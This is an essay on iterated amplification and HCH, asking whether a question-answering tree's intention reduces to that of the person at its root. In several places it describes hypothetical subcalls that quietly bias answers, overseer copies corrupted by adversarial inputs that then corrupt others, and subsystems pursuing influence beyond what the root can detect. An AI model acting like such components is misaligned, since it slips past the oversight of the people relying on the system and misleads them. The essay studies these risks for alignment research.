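# Is the intention of an amplified question-answering tree just the intention of the person at its root?

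## How an amplified question-answering tree works

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on questions that people can't answer, or judge answers to, without help. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed it in a series of essays that began in 2016. A person with a hard question breaks it into easier ones, gives those to copies or trained imitations of themselves, and puts together an answer from the replies. The copies may break up their questions in the same way, so one hard question can lead to a tree of smaller ones.

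The root is the person or model at the top, who receives the original question and writes the final answer. A subcall is one consultation of a copy or model further down, which receives a question and returns an answer. An amplified tree is the root together with every subcall that the original question sets off, directly or indirectly.

Part of the tree's appeal is the hope that if the person at the root has good intentions, and every helper is a copy of that person, the tree will have good intentions too. How reasonable this hope is depends on how the tree is set up, and mostly on what information each participant can see.

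### From one question to a tree

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) gives an example in which someone has twenty seconds and a question-answering system, A, to find out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Asked directly, A replies "I don't know." So the person asks A how to quantify solubility (by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water), how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), then answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. Amplification is the step from A to this better answerer, A⁺, which consists of the person plus as many calls to A as the time allows. A itself does not change, and the improvement comes from how the person chooses the questions and combines the replies.

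At first in the essay, only a "leader" may create subagents and question them. Then every subagent may create its own, and the arrangement becomes a tree. Christiano works out what this tree consists of by substitution. Let H be a person's input-output behaviour, tools included, and let ∅ be the policy that never answers. Then ∅⁺ is a computation that calls only H. ∅⁺⁺ calls H and ∅⁺, but ∅⁺ is itself just calls to H, so ∅⁺⁺ also reduces to calls to H. The same is true of every further step, although the number of calls grows exponentially.

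The limit of that sequence is very close to what Christiano calls HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Imagine a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, without end. If every Hugh forwards the question unchanged, no one ever answers it. The process finishes if each Hugh answers what he can and otherwise asks only about smaller pieces. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano offered it as his most precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment. He admitted that it had plenty of problems.

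Even a finite tree takes too much computation to run for every question, so distillation trains a faster model to imitate the tree's answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the training loop. A human expert H receives a question, asks a subquestion, gets an answer from the current model X, asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a reply. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict H's moves, so the human doesn't have to take part in every training example. H′ and X together then answer a large number of questions, and X learns to produce the same answers in a single step. X starts out random and its early replies are useless, so at first H answers whatever H can answer alone. X learns those answers, H uses them to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those, and so on.

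Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares this to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that used a computationally intensive search to improve on its network's initial outputs, then trained the network to predict the search's results. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Chi Nguyen writes that amplification adds some ability a and distillation loses some ability d, so a round is worth running only if a is larger than d.

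Each round must also preserve alignment, which Cotra lists among the conditions for success. Neither distillation nor calling an aligned model many times may introduce new aims. For the repeated calls, she offers only a hope, based on each copy making each individual decision as a human assistant would. This reasoning infers that the whole is aligned from the behavior of its parts.

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a graph, with a hand-written program replacing the human. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the problem, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. The researchers say these results don't show whether people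 can break up messy real-world questions.

In the loop as Christiano and colleagues ran it, only one level of the tree, the root and its direct calls to X, exists at a time. Deeper levels are present only indirectly, because X learned from earlier rounds in which the root consulted earlier versions of X. After training, even that one level is gone. They describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training", and the finished model may reach its answers by a quite different route. So an amplified tree can actually run, with hundreds of separate consultations, or a single network can approximate it.

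### What passes between nodes

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied this kind of delegation, describes a tree in which each worker has fifteen minutes and a small workspace. The workspace holds the question, the worker's subquestions so far with their answers, and a place for the reply. If the question is 351 × 5019, the top worker might ask for 300 × 5019 and get 1,505,700, ask for 50 × 5019 and get 250,950, ask for the sum of those two numbers and 5019, and reply 1,761,669. A separate worker handles each subquestion in the same kind of workspace and may split it further without the top worker knowing. The top worker sees the number that worker returns, but not the subquestions they asked or the alternatives they considered, and learns of their doubts only if they write them into the answer.

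The information passed down the tree is just as limited. A helper gets the wording of its question but not the thinking that led to it, and it doesn't see what the other helpers are doing. Its job is to return whatever most helps the node that called it. Messages can also carry pointers, which are labels that stand for a piece of data. The receiver may open a pointer or pass it on unopened, so a tree can work through a book without any one worker reading all of it. Some designs also restrict what each node may read.

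*Capability amplification* describes an extreme case in which a tree of people who have never learned calculus, each of whom has only one day, must write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps nothing could teach such a person the theory by evening. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, and the person at the root would give as their answer a book they did not understand. Christiano thought this sounded like a hard problem.

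Ought raises a related worry that the whole computation may go wrong because no one can see all of it, even if every worker does their best and makes no mistake that is visible locally. One remedy could be a command that turns the entire tree into data, so that a worker can ask questions about it. But if the tree is too big to read, the worker has to examine the data through more subcalls, which return more short answers. Ought expects this to be difficult, probably for the same reasons that it is difficult to solve any complex problem in small pieces.

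The point of a question can also be lost when someone splits it up. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension tasks that divide well, but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks revealed what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously, which was what the overseers wanted to know.

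### Root, trainer and end user

"The human" in iterated amplification can mean the person at the root, the trainer who supervises the system's training, or the end user whose question the system later serves. The trainer and the end user may each differ from the root, though people often speak as if there were only one human. In the 2018 experiments, the root for most of the training was H′, a model that predicts an expert's moves.

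In Christiano's usual picture, an engineer at Google trains the system, and the end user is anyone who visits google.com. When a visitor, Alice, types in a question, the tree works on what the agent should do, given that it is working for Alice and she has just asked this, rather than on her question directly. The engineer's side determines what "should" means here. If Alice wants the system's source code or help breaking into a bank, she will presumably get neither. Christiano concedes that the system would probably serve its users imperfectly because the engineers' motives are imperfect, and he compares this to people's relationships around other technologies.

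To say that a tree does "what the human wants" is therefore incomplete until one says which human.

### Intent alignment and corrigibility

Christiano calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, which is usually called intent alignment. This definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill, so a fully aligned assistant can still do damage by misreading an instruction or not knowing about a side effect. In a comment that Nguyen quotes, Christiano says that iterated amplification "isn't really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes", only catastrophes that the system causes on purpose.

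"What that person wants" is ambiguous. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer actually prefers oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, which goes by the description "whatever the employer wants", the assistant was trying to do what the employer wants, and apples were its guess at what that was. On the *de re* reading, which goes by the thing the employer actually wants, the assistant wasn't trying to do what the employer wants, because it never tried to buy oranges. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, so the assistant counts as aligned.

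He also says that the definition is extremely imprecise. One source of the imprecision is the word "trying", because it is unclear how to apply words like intention and motive to an AI system at all. Inferring the motive from the objective that the system was optimised for seems to be a mistake. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it is wrong to say that this is what people are trying to achieve. The definition is even harder to apply to a tree, because some or all of its many parts may be trying to do something, and the definition has no rule for deriving the tree's intention from theirs.

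Christiano also wants such systems to be corrigible. His *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word as broadly as possible, for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. In AI safety the word often has a narrower meaning, such as not resisting an off-switch. Christiano argues that corrigibility in his sense tends to reinforce itself. A system with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer would want it, and any successor system, to have a better one. He therefore thought amplification could tolerate some drift. A compound system's values may shift as it grows, but the system keeps trying to correct the shift unless it is large enough to break corrigibility. Christiano called his account "not at all formal". He later said he was less convinced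 that corrigibility is the right idea for what happens inside a tree, though he still thought it was a good way to reason about the finished system's behaviour.

### A tree of 780 subcalls and the price of one harm

Suppose each node asks five subquestions and the tree goes four levels below the root. That makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 subcalls. The root reads five of the answers, or 0.64 percent. Each of the other 775 is read only by the node that asked for it. In general, with b subquestions per node and d levels, the root reads a share of (b − 1)/(bᵈ − 1). Each extra level divides this share by roughly b, which brings it to 0.13 percent at five levels in this example.

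Reading only a small share of the tree's text is not necessarily a problem for the person at the root, just as chief executives read very little of what their companies write. It becomes a problem when something deep in the tree can reverse the final answer without any sign of it appearing at the root.

Suppose a town asks whether to replace its lead water pipes this year or next. In this invented example, acting now costs an extra $1.2 million, and delay harms 40 children. The root asks five questions, one of which is what the net benefit of acting now would be in dollars. The node that receives this question asks how much harm a year's delay would do. The node that receives that question asks how many children the delay would harm and what dollar figure to put on the harm to one child. The subcall that answers the last question is three levels below the root.

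| Price per child | Total harm from waiting | Net benefit of acting now | Tree's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | $800,000 | −$400,000 | Wait |
| $30,000 | $1,200,000 | $0 | Tie |
| $40,000 | $1,600,000 | +$400,000 | Act this year |

The answer changes at a price of 30,000 dollars, which is 1.2 million divided by 40. The root sees only the net figure, "minus 400,000 dollars". It can't tell from this that the building costs and the number of children were more or less matters of fact while the price was a value judgment, or that a somewhat higher price would have reversed the advice. It might well learn the price if it thought to ask for the assumptions behind the figure, but it can ask only five questions.

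Value judgments appear at this depth in the original proposal, where Christiano and colleagues sketch how a tree might compare two designs for a public transit system. The top question splits into usefulness, cost and risks. Cost splits into several headings, including how to trade immediate costs off against distant ones. That heading contains the item "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences," three levels below the root. Answering this means deciding how much the city should care about its own future, which could easily determine the choice between a cheap design and a durable one. The outline doesn't specify whose preferences "our" refers to. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining answers takes value judgments, and they hope X will learn to make those judgments while it learns everything else.

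Suppose the town's council would have priced the harm at 40,000 dollars if asked, but the subcall returned 20,000. Perhaps the subcall was trying to find the council's figure and guessed badly. Then it is like the assistant with the apples, and the tree has made an honest mistake. Or perhaps training biased the subcall towards low budgets, and it used 20,000 for that reason. Then something in the tree was trying to do something other than what the town wants. The root receives minus 400,000 dollars in both cases. A distilled model may have no subcall to examine, only a network that goes straight from the town's question to "wait".

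### Where the proposal stands

Christiano, in what is evidently his own reply to the forum question *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, still calls the method plausible for training superhuman systems, but says it isn't fleshed out and is limited in how capable it can make them. It is a form of scalable oversight, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) counts as one of two leading candidates for training agents on work that is hard to supervise, though it faces new difficulties when that work is alignment research. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, is much more critical in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026). He keeps the intuition, from the start of Christiano's programme, that an agent could judge each plan by what its supervisor, as they are now, would think of it, so that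 a plan to deceive the supervisor gets a low score before the agent acts on it. But he rejects the amplification and distillation algorithms as too weak to matter much, and calls that line of research a dead end. Part of his reason, argued in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), is that a model with frozen weights can't absorb a truly new body of concepts as a person does over weeks of study. Commenters disagreed, and one cited an open problem from the FrontierMath collection that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved.

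## The claim that the root is the only agent

On the delegation view, the root is the only agent in the tree and the subcalls are its tools. In the case of the town's tree and its hidden price, the person at the root wanted to know whether to replace the lead pipes this year, and used subcalls to find out, much as they might have used a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet isn't trying to do anything. So on this view, if the tree was trying to do something, it was whatever the person at the root was trying to do, and the subcall that returned 20,000 dollars was at worst a faulty part.

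People suggest this view by their choice of words much more often than they argue for it.

### Assistants, copies and subagents

William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) reports that Cotra's introduction describes amplification as an overseer solving problems with machine-learned assistants. To estimate what the method could achieve, Saunders asks what the overseer could do by delegating to copies of itself. Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes HCH as giving a human many more humans "they can order to help them". In Christiano's early essay on amplification, a "leader" creates "subagents".

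These descriptions put one party in charge and the others at its service. But none of these writers says that the helpers have no aims, and some of the wording suggests that they do. A subagent is, on the face of it, an agent. Nguyen warns that every extra subsystem brings some chance that its ultimate goal is to gain influence instead of helping the human, which implies that a subsystem can have goals. Where Nguyen's draft described the user approving the AI's actions, Christiano commented that the overseer would be a team of a human and AIs, because an unaided human couldn't understand what the AI was doing at all. So he seems to put the team in charge, not the person at the top of it.

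It would therefore be unfair to attribute the whole delegation view to any of them. The view is still worth stating exactly, because anyone who hopes that a well-meaning root will make the tree well-meaning is relying on something like it.

### Four claims and how they connect

The view combines four claims, which can come apart:

- **Identity:** whatever intention the tree has is the root's intention.
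- **Direction:** the root's intention guides what every subcall contributes.
- **Exclusion:** no subcall is an agent in its own right.
- **Safety:** if the root is trying to help, the whole tree is trying to help.

Safety is the claim that matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a tree. The natural argument for safety starts from identity, and the natural reasons to believe identity are direction and exclusion.

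Identity alone does not imply safety. If a tree has no intentions, identity is vacuously true of it, but safety is false because the tree isn't trying to help. Also, people usually have several intentions at once. If the person at the root wants to help the town and be home by five, a tree trying only to finish by five would satisfy the identity claim as it stands. To derive safety from identity, one must add that the tree has an intention, and that it includes the root's intention to help whenever the root has one.

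Safety does not imply identity. A tree's subcalls could help any root who means well but quietly give wrong answers to a root who is planning a burglary. This tree satisfies safety, because every well-meaning root gets a tree that is trying to help. It does not satisfy identity, because the burglar intends to commit a burglary and the burglar's tree does not.

Direction and exclusion are both needed to support identity. Direction alone leaves room for a second agent. For example, a junior lawyer may do everything that the senior partner's plan requires and also pad the bill. Exclusion rules out such an agent, but without direction the tree could still include contributions that the root never aimed at anything. A pricing subcall as mindless as a thermostat could push every answer towards low budgets, even though the tree's only agent never chose that.

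Even that doesn't quite prove the two intentions are identical, because it assumes that a whole can get its intentions only from agents inside it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules to produce replies in Chinese. Searle argued that nothing in this setup understands Chinese. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, draws the opposite conclusion in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He thinks the whole room can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. If understanding can belong to a whole without belonging to the person in it, someone who holds the delegation view needs to explain why intention can't.

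Exclusion has another problem because a subcall that asks its own questions is the root of a smaller tree. If the delegation view is true of trees in general, this subcall is the only agent in the smaller tree but is not an agent in the larger one.

A defender could reply that agency is relative, so the subcall is an agent with respect to its own question and a tool with respect to the root's. That may be right, and a sergeant is in roughly this position. But then a subcall that isn't an agent "in its own right" can still have aims, as long as they serve the root's, and this is the direction claim again. The identity claim doesn't have the same problem, because the smaller tree can have the subcall's intention while the larger tree has the root's.

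For security reasons, Christiano has considered a version of the method in which each copy of the overseer may look only at very short messages. Saunders observes that if the set of possible messages is finite, someone could in principle record the human's response to each one and replace the human with a lookup table. It is hard to see a lookup table as an agent, but this doesn't rescue exclusion. The restriction covers the original question as well as the replies from subcalls, so a table could replace the root too. The tree would then have no agents, and the delegation view needs one.

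### Nothing runs unless the root asks

The argument from origination is an argument for direction:

1. Every computation in the tree happens only because the root asked a question.
2. If a process happens only because an agent started it for some purpose, that purpose guides the process.
3. So the root's purpose guides everything that the subcalls do.

The argument is strongest when the subcalls have no existence outside the tree. A subcall begins with its question and ends with its answer, so it has no obvious aim of its own, whereas an employee who fetches a file may also be hoping for a promotion. Each subquestion also comes from a node that was working on the question above it, so a chain of purposes, and not just of causes, leads from any subcall up to the root.

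The first difficulty is with premise 2, because being a necessary cause of something is different from guiding it. A town that hires a surveyor is a necessary cause of the whole survey, including any parts the surveyor made up. But the town's purpose guides the survey only if a different purpose would have led to a different survey. The pricing subcall fails this test if it would have returned 20,000 dollars however much the root cared about children's health. The root's question would then explain why the subcall returned a price, but not why that price was 20,000 dollars rather than 40,000.

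Saunders describes a more extreme case, in which an input such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail corrupts one copy of the overseer in the tree, and that copy then tries to corrupt others. None of this would happen if the root had not asked a question, but no one would conclude that the root's intention was guiding the sabotage.

The chain of purposes answers this difficulty better than the chain of causes does, but a subcall gets the wording of its question without the thinking behind it. So the root's purpose can guide a distant subcall only to the extent that several rounds of rewording have preserved it.

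### The root writes the answer

The argument from the last word doesn't depend on how the subcalls came to their replies. It goes directly to identity:

1. Nothing leaves the tree except what the root writes.
2. The root can discard any reply that it receives.
3. An agent who could have rejected a contribution and lets it stand has made it their own.
4. So whatever the final answer is trying to do is what the root is trying to do.

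The root is like a newspaper editor. Reporters have their own opinions and ambitions, but an editor who can kill any story can't easily disown one that they read and chose to run. The root may have more control than the editor does. It can put the same question to three copies and take the majority answer, which Nguyen calls reliability amplification. It can also ask one subcall to look for faults in another's reply. On this argument, it doesn't matter if some subcalls are agents with bad aims, because those aims can't affect the tree's final answer unless the root lets them through.

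But a veto is only useful if the root has some way to tell biased replies from the rest. Suppose the root receives 100 replies, and 5 of them come from subcalls with a bias towards low budgets. If those 5 look like the rest, a root that throws out 20 replies at random will on average throw out one of the biased ones. That leaves 4 biased replies among 80, which is still 5 percent. The root could throw out every reply, but then it would be answering the question without any help from the tree.

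In the version with short messages, the designers limit how much information the root receives to protect each copy from inputs that might corrupt it. Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ would probably not be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ is the number of two-word phrases. A root that reads two words from a subcall can reject them, but it would rarely know why it should.

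Asking several copies helps only when their faults are independent. Nguyen illustrates this with Kim, who would almost never steal for fun but always would if a crush suggested it. A vote among several Kims prevents the rare theft for fun, but if they have all heard from the crush, they all vote to steal. A bias from training is likely to be shared, so three pricing subcalls might well all return 20,000 dollars and make the root more confident in a figure it should have questioned.

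The root is also limited because it can discard only what reaches it. In the town's tree, it receives a single net figure, so it cannot reject the price and keep the rest.

### Only the root knows what was asked

The argument from fixing the question starts from what was originally an objection to HCH. If the person at the top fails to get across what they want to know, no amount of delegation will repair this, because the helpers have only the words to go by. A subcall that is asked what the root meant can do no more than guess. This is a familiar problem in software engineering, where a team can listen to a careful explanation and still build the wrong thing. As an objection, the point is that HCH has a bottleneck at the top. But it also gives the root a role that no one else in the tree can take over:

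1. A reply is right or wrong only relative to what the original question meant.
2. Only the person at the top can settle what it meant.
3. Whoever settles what counts as success for a piece of work gives that work its aim.
4. So the tree's aim is the root's aim.

One answer to the original objection is to send the question unchanged to many separate teams, with pointers that let a confused worker look back up the tree for context. This would probably catch some misunderstandings, and it fits the argument fairly well because all the pointers lead back to the root. Of the three arguments for the delegation view, this one seems the best, because many things can start a process or block its output, but only the person asking can settle a misunderstanding about what they want to know.

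Even so, fixing the question does not fix the standards that a subcall uses to answer it. "What is the net benefit of acting now, in dollars?" can be clear to everyone and still leave open what an injury to a child is worth. If the root meant the net benefit at the price the council would choose, as a defender might say, then 20,000 dollars is the wrong price by the root's own standard. But a standard can make an answer wrong without having influenced it. An exam question determines which answers are correct, but it doesn't guide a student who picks one at random. Premise 3 does not distinguish the aim that work ought to serve from the aim that it does serve.

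Saunders gives an example in which a seemingly harmless breakdown changes the aim. Someone splits the question "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The answer to the first subquestion will be only an approximate model of the user's values. Answering the second then means looking for the action that scores highest on that model, which the user may hate. Saunders counts the split as not corrigible. The original question hasn't changed, and the person who asked it may have meant it sincerely, but the tree is now optimising for the approximation.

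Premise 2 is also hard to defend when the root is not the person who asked. In Christiano's google.com example, Alice types in the question and the root may be a model. Only Alice can settle what she meant, and she isn't in the tree. If settling the question gives the work its aim, the aim is Alice's and the root is one more tool. The argument from origination also leads back to Alice, since nothing in that tree runs until she presses a key, so neither argument gives a reason to stop at the root.

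### What the view would do for amplification

If the identity claim were true, and the tree had the root's intention to help, no one would need to prove that amplification preserves alignment, only that distillation does. A tree with an aligned model at its root would be aligned no matter how the root split the question, how many levels the tree had, or what the subcalls were like. Even a tree with 780 hostile subcalls would be trying to help if its root were kind.

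Christiano doesn't treat the root as the only agent. He hopes to show by induction that each step preserves alignment, but says the argument isn't trivial. In his replies to Yudkowsky, he denies that his case rests on the idea that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He plans to build weak agents that aren't doing problematic optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimisation, and then repeat the process. If the delegation view were right, it wouldn't matter how the agents were combined, and only the agent at the root would need to be free of problematic optimisation.

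The logic here is worth spelling out, because the safety claim is stronger than it may look. Compare two statements:

- If the root is trying to help, the tree is trying to help.
- If every node is trying to help, the tree is trying to help.

If a tree is trying to help whenever its root is, then it is also trying to help whenever every node is, since the root is one of the nodes. A single tree that isn't trying to help, although every node in it is, would therefore refute both claims. Yudkowsky holds that the claim about every node is false without some further assumption, and Christiano agrees that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation. If they are right, the safety claim is false as a general rule. The identity claim is then false too, unless its defender gives up the addition that made the safety claim follow from it.

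Some recent evidence on the same point comes from working systems. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, report that agents individually trained to be aligned can still act in misaligned ways as a group. This is weaker than a counterexample, since alignment training doesn't guarantee that each agent is trying to help. But it counts against assuming that good behaviour in individual agents will carry over to a group.

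The safety measures in Christiano's agenda also make more sense if the delegation view is false. Suppose each of 780 subcalls has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of acting on a bad motive. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁷⁸⁰, or about 54 percent. Replacing each subcall with a majority vote of three independent copies reduces that chance to about 0.23 percent, because the chance of a bad majority in any one vote is about three in a million. Nguyen presents reliability amplification as a way to keep the system from acting malignly. On the delegation view it could only be a way to reduce errors, because a tree with a good root would have no bad motives.

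Christiano also considers a well-meaning human who asks an oracle a question that causes it to optimise for something harmful. He concludes that the human and the oracle together are not aligned in situations where the human would ask such a question. This contradicts the safety claim, because the human at the top was trying to help throughout.

A defender of the delegation view could still say that only the human in this case had an intention, and that the oracle did harm without trying to do anything. They could say the same of any tree that goes wrong under a good root. This reply protects the identity claim by giving up the assumption that the tree always shares the root's intention to help, and without that assumption, a good root does not guarantee that the tree is trying to help.

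## What separates a tool from a subcall with discretion

Anyone who calls the subcalls tools needs a way to tell a tool from something else. Being below the root can't be the criterion, because whether everything below the root is a tool is the point in dispute. A more useful criterion is what settles the output:

*Something is a tool for a user if the user's instructions, plus facts the user could rely on in advance, settle its output.*

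Where these leave a question open, either chance settles it or someone has discretion, meaning the freedom to settle it themselves.

A person who types 351 × 5019 into a calculator doesn't need to know the answer in advance. They know that calculators multiply correctly, and given this and the keys they pressed, the only possible result is 1,761,669.

A lookup table is a harder case. Suppose a user opens a printed table of prices for various harms, by an author they have never heard of, and finds 20,000 dollars beside "injury to a child". The entry is fixed, so the table itself has no discretion. But it fails the test for this user, because nothing they asked for or knew made the price 20,000 dollars rather than 40,000. The author used their own discretion to set it beforehand. The table is still a tool in everyday speech, but the delegation view needs the stricter sense because it traces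 what the tools contribute back to the person using them.

| What the user consults | What the user can rely on | Who settles the price of an injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculator | It multiplies correctly | The user, who types it in |
| Printed table of prices | The entries don't change | The table's author, in advance |
| Clerk with a manual | The clerk follows the manual | The manual's author, or the clerk if the manual has no price |
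| Adviser | The adviser is honest and well informed | The adviser |

The same clerk can be a tool for one question and not for the next. If the user has read the clerk's manual and knows that it values an injury at 40,000 dollars, the clerk only saves them some work. If the manual only calls for "a reasonable figure", the clerk must choose one. People often go to an adviser for someone else's judgment, and what they know about the adviser narrows the range of likely answers but doesn't determine which one they will get.

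This test doesn't show whether something is an agent. The standard conception of agency, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ties it to acting intentionally and for reasons, which an entirely predictable person can do. If a user knows that an economist always prices an injury at 20,000 dollars and asks her anyway, she is a tool for that user on that question, but she still has her reasons for the figure. A die fails the test but is not an agent. So if every subcall passed, that would be good evidence for the direction claim but would not prove the exclusion claim.

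In the town's tree, the subcall that priced the harm fails the test, at least for the root. It was asked what dollar figure to put on the harm to one child, and 40,000 dollars is as good an answer as 20,000. The root didn't write this question or know that anyone would ask it. The result would be different if the root knew that every subcall uses a price the council has published.

Less knowledge than that might be enough. With 40 children and an extra cost of 1.2 million dollars, any price from 35,000 to 45,000 dollars gives a net benefit of 200,000 to 600,000 dollars. A root that could rely on this range would know that the answer was to act this year, even without knowing the price. But a range of 20,000 to 45,000 dollars allows anything from a net loss of 400,000 dollars to a net benefit of 600,000, so the subcall's choice of price decides what the town does. If the subcall is a copy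 of the root, the root might be able to predict that choice, but predicting a judgment isn't obviously the same as making it.

### Saunders's three pictures

The discretion people in a tree have depends largely on how thoroughly someone prepares them. William Saunders describes three ways to picture the human in HCH.

In the Mechanical Turk picture, named after Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, Bob works as one node of the tree. He sees only his own question, thinks briefly, sends subquestions to other workers and combines their replies into an answer. The case for safety is that Bob means well and reasons as humans do, and that the workers write to each other in ordinary language, which someone could monitor.

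In the Lookup Table picture, an AI safety team writes down 100 million questions that they claim capture all human reasoning. For each one, they write the subquestions to ask and some simple code to combine the replies. The "human" in HCH is a call to this table, so safety depends on whether the team's rules are good rather than on Bob's good intentions.

In the Overseer's Manual picture, Bob returns, but he has studied the team's manual on how to split up questions. The team has run experiments with people like him and monitors his work, so they understand what he is likely to do. He is in effect a compressed version of the table, and he is used only because the full table is too large to write down. Saunders compares this to translating ten-word English sentences into German. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings. Few of these are sentences, but the sentences alone are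 far too many to list with their translations, though a person can learn to translate any one of them.

So Bob has the discretion in the first picture, the team has it in the second, and in the third they share it.

Saunders thinks the Mechanical Turk picture leaves out the team's design work, which could be what keeps HCH safe as it grows. Without that work, he would find it hard to trust the system not to hand control to an unsafe process. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in a comment that part of the original appeal was that a system could learn human ways of reasoning without researchers having to find and solve every critical problem beforehand. With a table, they seem to have to do that again. Saunders partly agreed. He noted that Bob can understand a question despite a typo that would make a table fail, although the team could add misspelled versions of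 the questions, or a thousand sanity checks.

### High and low bandwidth

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders also distinguishes two kinds of overseer, the person whose way of answering questions the system builds on. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can read as much of the input as time allows. The main requirement is that they are trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a finite set, though they can pass other material along unread. Saunders had pictured Christiano's approach with high-bandwidth oversight, but later concluded that Christiano meant the low-bandwidth kind.

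The restriction is severe. Christiano guesses that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs is safe, which limits each input to about ten words of typical English, five arbitrary lowercase letters, or six pixels of a coarse greyscale image. He guesses that a set of 10³⁰ is unsafe, and that size allows about 38 words, 20 letters or 24 pixels.

Christiano is comfortable with the smaller number partly because people could check a set of that size for attacks, which are inputs that would turn an overseer against the task. Ten people who each invent a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, would produce about 2 million a year. He suspects they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often by searching for them as by picking questions at random. That would be enough to test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack.

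A finite set of inputs would also let a table of recorded responses replace the person. If the person's answers vary, whoever compiles the table can repeat each input several times and store the distribution of answers. The table works only if the person starts each question with no memory of earlier ones, since those memories would count as further input. Filling a table of 10⁸ entries would take about 8,300 person-years at ten minutes per entry and 2,000 working hours a year. A table of 10³⁰ entries would take more than 30 trillion years, even at a billion entries a second.

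A short input can still require a value judgment, though. The question "What is the harm to one child worth in dollars?" is only ten words long, but whoever fills in its entry has to choose a figure.

### "Human transistors"

Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) raises the worry that people who see only such small pieces, a few words at a time, can't use much of what they know about a task. In the comments, he asked whether this amounted to using people as "human transistors" to carry out a mechanical computation and, if so, why one wouldn't just run the algorithm on a computer.

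Christiano gave two reasons, and thought the first was more important. The algorithm might work but be exponentially slow, in which case amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete. And even people limited to small inputs have much more expressive power than anything hand-coded. Wei Dai replied that an algorithm in the human's place would be enough to get the speed-up. Christiano didn't dispute this, and gave that scenario a probability of about 50 percent if amplification works at all. Saunders added that instructing a person in ordinary language is much easier than writing a formal algorithm, though the result is harder to verify.

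They then argued about translation. The only way Wei Dai could think of for a low-bandwidth tree to match a neural translator was to copy the network's operations, with each person acting as a transistor or "human neuron". Christiano suggested splitting a sentence in two in every possible way, asking for the likely meanings of each half, and then asking how plausible each combination is. A twenty-word sentence has 19 such splits, each of which leads to more, so the full tree is exponentially large. But unlike transistors, the people in it have to use their judgment, because Christiano's sketch gives them some guidance but no formula for plausibility.

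Subcalls are hard to treat as tools if the people in the tree contribute something that no one has managed to write down as a rule, because their instructions then don't determine their output. If they contribute nothing of that kind, someone else has already determined it.

### Whoever wrote the table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation by looking up every reply. A large team of programmers has listed all the sensible conversations that fit into an hour, perhaps with the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine finds the ones that match the conversation so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits is its programmers'. If it makes a clever pun, the programmers might say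 that their colleague Jones thought of it. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes, though on either account it was Jones who thought of the pun.

By the same reasoning, if a subcall looks up harm to one child in its table and finds 20,000 dollars, whoever wrote that entry priced the harm. Some courts similarly look to the programmer's state of mind when a program makes a contract. Block contrasts his machine, whose programmers never hear the questions, with a two-way radio, where the person who thinks up the replies has to hear them. Like Block's programmers, the team that wrote the price into the table would have known nothing about this town, its pipes or its council.

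Block makes an exception for machines whose engineers build in general ways of learning and solving problems. He thinks such a machine's intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. The subcalls in a working system would mostly be trained models, and probably no one wrote down the figure of 20,000 dollars for them to look up. The judgment may then have no human author, but it still isn't the root's, even if we call the subcall a tool.

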